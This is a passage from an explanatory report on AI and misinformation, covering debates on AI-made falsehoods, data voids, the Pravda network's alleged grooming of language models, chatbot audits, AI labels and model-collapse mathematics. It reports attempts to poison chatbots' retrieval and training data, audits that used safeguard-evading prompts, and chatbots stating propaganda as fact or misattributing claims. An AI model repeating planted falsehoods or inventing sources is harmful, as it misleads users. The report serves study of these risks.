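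They argued similarly that most people would not see better-made falsehoods, since their news comes mainly from a few established outlets. Personalised messages would still need a way to reach their targets, and the bottleneck was the cost of reaching people more than the cost of writing to them. Past influence operations, which mostly failed for lack of an audience, support this last point.

AI-generated text increases the number of false stories, but this increases the total number of reposts only if the average per story doesn't fall proportionally. Simon, Altay and Mercier in effect argue that the average would fall. Suppose a community will repost false stories 1,000 times a week, however many are available. If the number of stories grows from 200 to 2,000, the average falls from five reposts per story to 0.5.

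None of the studies of AI content settles whether AI-generated falsehoods replace other falsehoods or add to them. AI-generated posts could have gained their 16% advantage in reposts over other falsehoods by taking attention away from them. EDMO's 15% is ambiguous in the same way. If AI-generated stories replaced 15 of every 100 falsehoods, the total is still 100. If they were added to 100 existing falsehoods, the total is now about 118, and AI's share is also 15%. To tell which happened, researchers would need to measure how many false stories people saw in total before and after the models arrived.

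Evidence from breaking news gives some support to the idea that AI-generated falsehoods replace other falsehoods. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* observed that generated content had spread only sporadically, even when people badly wanted information and little of it was reliable. Recycled videos and out-of-context pictures spread instead. By September 2026, AI-generated flood videos were among Europe's most widespread false content, but old footage of other floods could have served the same purpose.

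The argument about quality is weaker. Simon, Altay and Mercier write that because misinformation is so rare, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news to tip the scales. But harm can grow well before that point. Suppose people read 9,800 reliable articles and 200 false ones. If AI adds 5% to the reading of reliable articles and 50% to the reading of false ones, reliable news gains 490 readings and false news only 100. That is below their threshold, but people now read 50% more false articles, and the false share has risen from 2% to 2.8%.

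A story whose R is already close to 1 can spread much further without becoming many times more appealing. Reliable stories that spread through sharing would benefit in the same way. But a false story that hardly anyone shares gains almost nothing from better writing, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect. Their conclusion is therefore safer for the many falsehoods that go unnoticed than for the few that come close to spreading widely.

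### Replies and revisions

Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy*, published midway through the 2024 elections, accepted that the effect on voters had seemed minimal so far but warned against a false sense of security. Fact-checkers at EDMO attribute the growth of AI-generated disinformation to the low cost of convincing fakes and to platforms that pay for engagement. People who make money from views will produce whatever attracts views, and ranking systems can show it to users who never looked for it.

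Someone who watches an invented video of a volcano may want spectacle and have no interest in conspiracy theories or partisan stories. The X data fit this explanation, since AI-generated posts were about twice as likely as other misleading posts to be about entertainment, and they came from smaller accounts. Posts rated more believable also tended to receive fewer likes and views. Demand for spectacle could be far larger than demand for political misinformation, but someone who enjoys a fake eruption may not come away believing anything important.

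In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) restated the case after the 2024 elections, with the same conclusion. They argue that the predicted flood of persuasive fakes did not materialise and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. This is good evidence that elections are hard to swing, but it bears less directly on spread, because a false story can circulate more widely without changing how people vote.

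The 2023 paper set aside the idea that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, calling it entirely speculative. The 2025 paper by Simon and Altay has a section on human–AI relationships, and also covers the new ways people get information and the fear that nobody will know what is real. Experiments have since shown that chatbots can change beliefs a good deal when people agree to talk to them, which makes part of the original argument look too confident. Another part has held up well, because tailoring the message to the individual added very little.

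Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged in 2023 that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with strong news media, and that the effects elsewhere could be worse. They did not discuss in detail the mistakes chatbots make when well-meaning people use them, because they considered the subject beyond the scope of their commentary and too dependent on constantly changing versions of the tools. They also saw no clear route by which such errors would spread and become a significant risk to society. Their argument depends on people choosing reliable sources and ignoring most others, which offers less protection when people ask a chatbot a question and it picks the sources.

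## What chatbots repeat from the web

A website that hardly anyone visits can reach readers through a chatbot even if nobody shares it, as long as a search engine lists its pages and the chatbot uses them.

### From a web page to an answer

Suppose an obscure website claims that the mayor of Dev's town hid a report about lead in the tap water. No such report exists. Dev hears the rumour and asks a chatbot, "Why did the mayor hide the lead report?" The model turns his question into search terms that carry over its false premise. The search engine returns pages that match those terms, and a page written around the false claim matches them better than the water company's general page on water quality. The chatbot selects passages from a few results, and the model writes a summary using those passages and what it learned in training. The summary may reject the claim, attribute it to the website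 or state it as fact. Finally, the chatbot adds links to its sources, which Dev may never open.

The links given with an answer do not fully show where it came from. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. A few of these claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation.

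Dev's question falls into a data void, a search topic on which few reliable pages exist. If a search engine picked ten results at random from a topic with 20 false pages and 2,000 reliable ones, as a famous conspiracy theory might have, the chance that at least one result was false would be about 9.5%. With only five reliable pages, eight of the ten results would be false on average. Real search engines rank pages by relevance and reputation, which makes false results even less likely for the famous theory but helps little when there are hardly any reputable pages to rank. The model can also use what it learned in training to contradict a false page about a famous claim, but for a claim that someone invented last week, it has only the pages.

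Some data voids never fill, because journalists seldom report that something did not happen. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media said Russia had captured. There was no capture for mainstream outlets to report. GDI asked the model Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the village. Some answers said there was no evidence, some attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, with or without a caveat, and some stated it as fact.

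### The Pravda network

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that launched in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The French agency VIGINUM identified the network in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administered it. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network had grown to about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit organisation, estimated their output at 3.6 million articles a year.

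Few people read the network's sites. The main English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers each, and its X accounts had an average of 23.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project suggested that the network, which published an enormous amount without attracting readers, probably existed to influence language models. It called this tactic LLM grooming. The pages could influence models through retrieval or through training, which a later section examines. NewsGuard reports that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

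Neither point proves what the network's operators intended. Dougan's speech shows that one propagandist had the idea, but NewsGuard names a different man, Yevgeny Shevchenko, as TigerWeb's owner. Automatic copying costs so little that an operator might continue even without readers, particularly if a sponsor pays for volume. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

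The evidence of intent is better for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 of the agency's internal documents, which set out plans to influence search engines and chatbots. A project for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages, with hundreds of edits a month. Another called for an imitation of Wikipedia about Armenian politics. At least three such sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents do not show that any chatbot repeated the agency's material.

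Planting a claim sometimes works. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, reports that members of a Reddit forum once got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Although a great deal has been written about Trump, presumably none of it specifically denied that he had rabies.

### Why two audits disagreed

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. For each claim, its analysts asked a neutral question (the "innocent" prompt), asked a question worded as if the claim were true ("leading"), and tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation ("malign"), sometimes by including instructions for getting around its safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48%, and did neither in 18%. Fifty-six answers linked to false stories on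 Pravda sites.

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions each, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four answers used them to support a claim.

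The prompts probably explain much of the gap between 34% and 5%. If chatbots repeated a claim in, hypothetically, 70% of answers to malign prompts, 25% of answers to leading ones and 5% of answers to innocent ones, the average would be 33%, but a person asking in good faith would get a false answer only one time in 20. NewsGuard's headline figure is compatible with these rates. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Truth Social, Trump's social network, had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim that Zelensky had banned it. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and requested a yes or no, which invites the model to check the claim.

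The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it urged caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Timing may also have mattered, because by April NewsGuard's own report debunking the claims was online and partly filled the void the audit had measured. In an informal test that November, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

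Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining Pravda links to data voids. Three of their questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited a Pravda site. The 160 answers to five questions from NewsGuard contained 14 such citations. The other five questions asked about details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia, and their 160 answers contained 20. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

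That would be true of grooming through training, but an operator who relied on retrieval would succeed exactly where reliable pages are missing. The researchers reply that the network copies everything, famous or obscure, and does not seem to aim at these voids. This is a fair argument about intent, but it makes little difference to the person who gets the false answer, because a void does harm only when someone has put a false page in it. Riddle, a website about Russian politics, also considers the two audits' findings compatible.

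GDI tested the effect of propaganda sites directly by asking Claude the same questions with and without a list of 191 sites to exclude. The list reduced the number of answers with such sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. Yet about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before (10 and 13 of 34, too few to show a difference). The claims had presumably spread to pages not on the list. NewsGuard had warned of this, since the Pravda sites copy stories that are also available elsewhere.

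### The audits of 2026

NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots in July 2026 with 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots refuted the story in about three quarters of their answers. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

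This audit also compared chatbots with ordinary search, which earlier audits had not done. NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though this standard was lenient toward search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries refuted most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to refute most of them. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

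A chatbot's caveat can come too late in its answer to help the reader. When NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, the chatbot attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

Demos, a British think tank, tested five AI models on stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. One story was that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another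 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claims in some way. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a model that was never part of the public ChatGPT and had since been retired.

Miller (2026), who led the Demos research, argues in *AI Manipulation* that the foundation had set up its pages for machines to read. He notes that 98% of them let AI crawlers copy their text, but so does any website that gives crawlers no instructions. The 437 different links through which the answers cited the foundation's material are more telling, because they made one source look like many. *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but does not accept that Russia rigged the sites to achieve this.

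GDI's audit of October 2026 used only questions from known data voids and produced the highest figures.

| Audit | Questions | Answers that repeated or failed to refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda claims, including malign prompts | 34% repeated it |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Yes-or-no questions, some famous | 5% supported it |
| NPR, July 2026 | Recent state propaganda, neutral and leading | About 25% did not refute it |
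| Miller, July 2026 | Stories from one fake organisation | 16.6% served the propagandists' aim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Known data voids only | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) repeated it |

The 70% of answers that GDI counted as repeating the claim include some that attributed it to Russian state media and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude and Mistral repeated the claim at similar rates, but Claude presented it as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

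No audit uses a random sample of the questions people ask chatbots, and only the companies have the records to provide one. If one question in 1,000 fell into a void like GDI's, and 20% of the answers to those questions stated the falsehood as fact, then two in every 10,000 answers would be false in this way. Any one user would rarely see such an answer, but 100 million questions would produce 20,000 of them.

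Where reliable pages exist, chatbots can find corrections that a reader would miss. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that the only rebuttal of one conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and that a chatbot found it and summarised it for him. He recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better. A chatbot's answer can also reveal where a claim came from. When NPR asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media.

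### Conspiracy theories and the wording of a search

Conspiracy theories pose a different problem because many of them are widely written about. In late 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, posing as someone "casually curious" (*Just Asking Questions*, 2026). Most answers described the theory as a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. The clear exception was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, where every chatbot tended to present rival theories alongside the official account and encourage further reading about them. Decades of books and forums contain so much speculation about the assassination that a model summarising the available text will include it unless its developers have trained it not to.

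The researchers infer that developers had done so selectively. The chatbots most openly criticized racist theories, such as the claim that elites are replacing white populations, and firmly rejected theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. They responded less effectively to theories about recent events, such as the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024. Grok-2 Mini's "Fun Mode" performed worst, joking about whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election and leaving the question open. Google's Gemini declined to answer 36 questions, many of them political. All these models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

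The chatbots were no more compliant when asked leading questions, countering the theory in 78% of those answers and 73% of answers to neutral questions. Wording did matter in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, a January 2026 study by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam. It compared searches about chemtrails, the old theory that aircraft trails are secret attempts to alter the weather, with searches about "15-minute cities", neighbourhoods planned so that residents can reach daily services quickly. Some people believe these neighbourhoods are a scheme to confine and monitor residents. Google's AI Overviews for this newer theory presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate in 12.5% of cases. Problems were most common when the search used believers' vocabulary, such as "15 minute city segregation".

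Wording may act at a different step in each case, which would help reconcile the two results. "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" states a well-known claim, so the model can recognise and answer it. "15 minute city segregation" directs the search engine towards pages that use the same words, many of them written by believers, without stating a claim. A person's search terms can therefore lead them into a data void even on a topic with plenty of reliable pages. Google's record on chemtrails suggests that companies can reduce this problem. After researchers criticised its chemtrail results in 2015, Google demoted the problematic pages, and its AI summaries now rarely mention the theory.

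### Encyclopedias as intermediaries

A false claim is harder to filter once a reference work has repeated it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly used Pravda sites as sources. A chatbot that blocks every Pravda domain can still repeat a Pravda claim it finds on Wikipedia and cite Wikipedia for it, and readers have good reason to trust Wikipedia more than an unknown news site. Wikipedia's volunteers can, however, find and remove such sources.

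In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its model Grok. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT was citing Grokipedia, mainly on more obscure subjects. If Grok misreads a page or invents a detail, the error appears in an encyclopedia article, which another company's chatbot can then cite as a source. Checking ChatGPT's answer against Grok's might then not reveal the error.

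### When one AI signal looks like many opinions

If many people receive the same answer from an AI system and then state their views in public, their agreement can look like independent evidence. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version of this problem. A platform attaches an AI label, "true" or "false", to a news story. Users judge the story one after another. Each sees the label and all earlier judgements, and also has a private impression of the story.

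Suppose a private impression is right 70% of the time and the label 85% of the time, and that true and false stories are equally common. The label gives odds of 17 to 3 in its favour, and an impression gives odds of 7 to 3. If the label is "true" and the first user's impression is "false", the combined odds are (17/3) ÷ (7/3), or about 2.4 to 1 that the story is true, so she says "true". She would have said the same if her impression had agreed with the label, so the next user learns nothing from her judgement. He therefore follows the label too, as does everyone after him. This happens whenever the label is at least as accurate as one person's impression, a threshold that Lu and colleagues call the Gateway.

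Someone who mistook ten such judgements for independent opinions would calculate the odds that the story was true as (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. The real odds are still 17 to 3, a probability of 85%, because the label is the only evidence anyone has used.

A weaker label leaves room for correction. Suppose it is right only 60% of the time and is wrong about this story, and let q be the accuracy of a private impression. If the first user's impression is wrong too, it reinforces the label and everyone follows. If her impression is right, she contradicts the label. A second correct impression then settles the matter in favour of the truth, while a wrong one cancels hers and returns the group to where it began. The chance C that the group ends up right therefore satisfies

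C = q × [q + (1 − q)C], so C = q²/(1 − q + q²)

When q is 0.7, the group corrects 62% of wrong labels and keeps 89% of correct ones. Above the Gateway, the group always follows the label, whether it is right or wrong. Trusting a poor label too much is especially harmful. In simulations with a label that was right 55% of the time, the group was right about 77% of the time if people treated the label as weak evidence, but only 55% if they deferred to it.

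People defer less than the theory predicts. Lu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which groups of 11 judged news stories, some with a label that was right 75% of the time. The participants' own impressions were barely better than chance, so they should all have followed the label. On average, they gave it half as much weight as their own impression. They still gave it as much weight as three or four earlier judgements by other people, or about six if they saw the label first. However, about 20% of participants belonged to a type that gave the label at least as much weight as their own impression.

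Unlike this label, a chatbot's answer is private, can change from one request to the next, and comes with reasons. The study's percentages therefore don't apply to chatbots, but the double counting does. In the simulations, the best remedy was to give each user an independent AI prediction. With this remedy, even a crowd that trusted AI too much corrected about 97% of errors. Using several chatbots would provide this independence only if they relied on different sources. Suppose three people Farid follows each ask a different chatbot about the mayor's lead report, and all three chatbots retrieve the same false page. Farid then sees the claim from three real people, which is enough for him to repeat it. If the chatbots find the water company's denial instead, the same three people may tell him that the rumour is false.

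## What happens to rare claims when models train on model output

A claim that enters a model's training data can outlast the web page it came from, because later models may learn it from that model's output. Most research on this loop began with the worry that models would become useless if they learned from each other, but its methods also help to work out what happens to a fringe claim.

### Sampling, fitting and resampling

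*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as the damage that builds up when each model in a series learns from the previous model's output. In early collapse, the models lose rare content. In late collapse, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

Suppose people have written 1,000 documents about a town's tap water, and one claims the water is poisoned. The simplest possible model learns only how common each claim is, which for this one is 0.1%. The model then writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 0.1% chance of containing the claim. A second model learns from the new documents alone, writes another 1,000, and so on.

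On average, one of the new documents contains the claim, but the actual number varies. If a claim has share p and the model writes n documents, the chance that none of them contains it is

(1 − p)^n

If one of 1,000 original documents contains a claim, and a model trained on them repeats it at the same rate, there is a 37% chance that the claim will be missing from a sample of 1,000 documents the model generates. A second model trained on a sample without the claim never produces it, and no later model in the series can bring it back. If ten of the original documents contained the claim, the chance of losing it in the first round would be 0.004%.

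A claim that survives the first round can still disappear later, because the number of copies keeps changing at random. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. By the paper's formula for Poisson counts, a claim that starts with one copy has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. With ten copies the chance is 18%, and with 100 it is practically zero.

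If the series of models goes on long enough without any outside text, every document will eventually make the same claim. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a claim's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, p. Random sampling doesn't change a claim's average share, and the final share is either 0 or 100%, so the average can stay at p only if the claim reaches 100% with probability p. A fringe claim with a share of 0.1% therefore has a 999 in 1,000 chance of disappearing and a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over.

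The same reasoning shows that sampling does not reduce the total amount of fringe content on average, but concentrates it in fewer claims. If 100 different fringe claims start with one copy each, about 16 will remain after ten generations, with an average of about six copies each.

Corrections can also disappear. If ten documents repeat a rumour and only one refutes it, the refutation is far more likely than the rumour to be gone after ten generations. Obscure rumours often have few rebuttals, so random loss could remove the evidence against a false claim before the claim itself.

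### A bell curve that narrows

Some content varies along a scale, such as the figures that documents give for the lead in the town's water. Suppose these figures follow a bell curve with variance σ². A model estimates the mean and variance from n figures, then generates n new ones for the next model.

The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the figures from their own mean. That mean comes from the same figures, so it lies closer to them than the true centre does. The estimate is too low by σ²/n on average, which leaves σ²(1 − 1/n). Each generation repeats the error, and after k generations the average variance is

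σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k

With n = 100, the variance falls by 1% per generation, to 37% of its original value after 100 generations. If the centre has not moved, the share of figures more than two original standard deviations above it falls from 2.3% to about 0.05%.

Statisticians can remove the error by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. Shumailov and colleagues used this corrected estimate and proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. It shrinks because the random errors multiply. An estimate that is 50% too high followed by one that is 50% too low leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the variance, even though the two errors average to zero. Suresh and colleagues showed that the number of generations this shrinkage takes grows roughly in proportion to n, so it is very large for large datasets.

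The centre of the curve also wanders, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the previous one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that this wandering, not the loss of variety, makes the models in the proof drift ever farther from the original data. In the example, the last models would all give nearly the same figure for the lead, and that figure could be well above or below the original average.

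### Experiments with real models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on a language model by training OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each passage, trained a new copy of the original model on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. The models got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into every round, performance fell only slightly.

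The later models also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced. The simple model of the water documents can only lose claims, but a real language model makes errors that its successors can learn. A falsehood that no person ever wrote could enter the training data this way.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested whether random sampling alone can explain the loss of rare content. Le trained very simple models, which predict each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks, some written by the previous model and the rest taken fresh from the book. Le then counted how many words outside the 1,000 most common were still in the training text after 12 generations. The table gives the results for Darwin, as a fraction of the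 number in the first training text.

| Fresh text in each round | Rare words still present | Rare words the fresh text alone would supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | None |
| 10% | 49% | 15% |
| 30% | 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% |

A calculation that assumed only random sampling matched each of these series to within three percentage points. Including 10% fresh human text more than doubled the number of rare words that survived.

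Filtering for likely text made the loss much worse. Le used a model trained on separate passages of the book to rate the generated text, and kept the half it rated most likely. Only 2% of the rare words survived, compared with 20% when Le discarded a random half. Developers who filter training data for text that looks normal might therefore remove rare claims, including true ones, much faster than random removal would.

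In Le's tests, OPT-125m still had 59% of its rare words after ten generations without fresh text, more than the 33% expected from random sampling. These words probably came from the pretrained model that every generation started from, which had learned them from a much larger collection of text. A developer who builds a new model on top of an old one could preserve fringe claims in the same way.

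Le also built a world of 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between model generations. The faster the facts changed, the more often the models gave answers that had once been true. Models that started from their predecessor's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) retained more when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed. Models might similarly repeat claims from news stories that journalists have since corrected.

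### What changes when human text stays in the mix

The worst results all assume that each generation's data replace the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that existing text stays on the internet after a model is trained on it. They trained series of small language models on short children's stories and compared two procedures. In one, each model learned only from its predecessor's stories. In the other, each model learned from the original stories and those of all earlier models. The models' errors grew in every test of the first procedure and stayed level or fell in the second.

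They also proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If c is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is c × n when data are replaced. When data accumulate, it is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The ith batch makes up only 1/i of the collection when it arrives, so its squared influence is 1/i². The sum of these squares never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is therefore ten times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second.

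Keeping the original human text as model output accumulates also preserves rare claims, including false ones. If ten of the original 1,000 documents claim that the water is poisoned, those documents stay in the collection, so the claim can't vanish from it. If each new model adds 1,000 documents and repeats claims in proportion to their share of the collection, the claim's share still drifts. But by the same sum of squares, it will usually settle within about a quarter of a percentage point of 1%.

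These experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about human knowledge. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" children's stories, so that test used no human text. A stable average error can also hide the loss of unusual details. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates faces, accumulating data preserved broad features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear.

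In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) found another kind of hidden loss in small pictures of clothing. After six rounds, a program still classified more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Someone who checked only how often a conspiracy theory appeared in a model's output could likewise miss a change in the claims made about it.

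Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new human text after the first round, but in practice people keep writing. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied a bell curve fitted to a growing collection of data, where each batch is an unlabeled mix of new real data and generated data. They proved that the estimates eventually converge on the true curve if a fixed fraction of each batch is real, however small.

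The estimate of the centre improves at the best possible rate as long as less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly above that. In this setup, doubling the data halves the squared error at the best rate. If 90% of each batch is generated, halving it takes about 32 times as much data. The estimate still converges if the fraction of real data shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough.

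Other results sound much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. The disagreement is partly about how to define collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. A model that stops improving has collapsed under one definition, but not under another that requires its errors to grow without limit.

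Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated how long total collapse would take in the simplest case, where a model only learns how common each item is. The number of generations is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of variety. With about a quadrillion words and word fragments of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. They still expect models to lose some rare content, but say it is unclear how much and how fast. This loss of rare content is the part of their forecast relevant to fringe claims, and it has the least evidence.

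### When recycling amplifies a claim

The theory so far mostly assumes that models repeat claims in proportion to how often they occur in the training data. If models repeat some claims disproportionately often, human text may no longer be enough to keep a claim's share stable.

A simple formula illustrates this. Let h be the share of human-written documents that state a claim as true, and s the fraction of the training data that the previous model wrote. Let a be the model's tendency to repeat the claim, so that a = 2 means it states the claim twice as often as its training data did. If x is the claim's current share of the training data, its share in the next round is

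next x = (1 − s)h + s × a × x

Take h = 1%, s = 0.3 and a = 2, and start with x at 1%. The next share is 0.7% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.3%, the one after is 1.48%, and the one after that is 1.59%. The increases get smaller because human text keeps diluting the claim. The share stops changing when both sides of the formula are equal, which happens at

x = (1 − s)h/(1 − sa), as long as sa is below 1.

In this example, the share settles at 0.7%/0.4, or 1.75%. The expression has the same form as the average size of a cascade, 1/(1 − R), with sa in place of the reproduction number R. Each statement of the claim in one round of training data leads to an average of sa statements in the next. The table shows where the share settles when 1% of human documents make the claim.

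| Tendency to repeat the claim (a) | 10% of data generated | 30% generated | 60% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92% | 0.74% | 0.45% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1.06% | 1.27% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.13% | 1.75% | Keeps growing |

In the last case sa is 1.2, so each round contains more statements of the claim than the one before, until a can no longer stay at 2. If a model repeats a claim in proportion to how often it appears in the training data, the claim's share stays at 1% however much text the model writes. The amount of generated text therefore affects the share only when the model is biased toward or against the claim.

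The formula is an illustration, and nobody has measured the value of a for a conspiracy theory. It also leaves out chance, deliberate flooding and any effect of the model on what people write. Le argues that the last effect matters because people who ask a model instead of finding things out for themselves stop supplying new knowledge. If they also repeat the model's errors, h will rise along with x.

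Taori and Hashimoto studied the same problem in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), two years before model collapse was widely reported. In a set of photographs of female health workers, two thirds might be nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish them. A program that always picks the likelier label will call all of them nurses. If people post its labels online and a later program learns from them, doctors will become rarer in the data. A program that labels a random two thirds as nurses and the rest as doctors leaves the proportions unchanged.

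They proved that if the bias in a model's output exceeds the bias in its training data by at most δ, the total increase over any number of rounds is at most δ/(1 − s), where s is the share of new data that is generated. If δ is one percentage point, the limit is 1.4 points when s is 30% and 10 points when s is 90%. In their experiments with language models, toxic and repetitive text increased over successive rounds, but much less when the models chose words at random according to their probabilities than when they searched for the most likely sentence.

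Most chatbots fall between these two methods. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely words. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the probabilities it has learned, while at 0.5 it squares them and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If two one-word answers have probabilities of 1% and 99%, a model at a temperature of 0.5 gives the rarer one only 0.01% of the time, which makes *a* about 0.01.

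However, a claim can be rare on the web and still be the most common answer to a particular question. In the earlier example of a data void, 20 pages repeated a false claim and five were reliable. If the model learns an 80% probability for the false answer, it will give that answer 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. If 30% of the training data is generated and 80% of human pages still make the claim, its share among pages on the subject would settle at about 85%. Favoring likely answers removes fringe views from well-covered topics, but it also strengthens false claims that hardly anyone has rebutted.

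Safety training also pushes *a* below 1 when it teaches chatbots to refute a conspiracy theory they are asked about, because the refutation mentions the claim without stating it as true. But developers can only train a model this way for theories they know about, and the audits of chatbots found weaker answers on recent events than on famous theories.

### Models that rewrite each other's text

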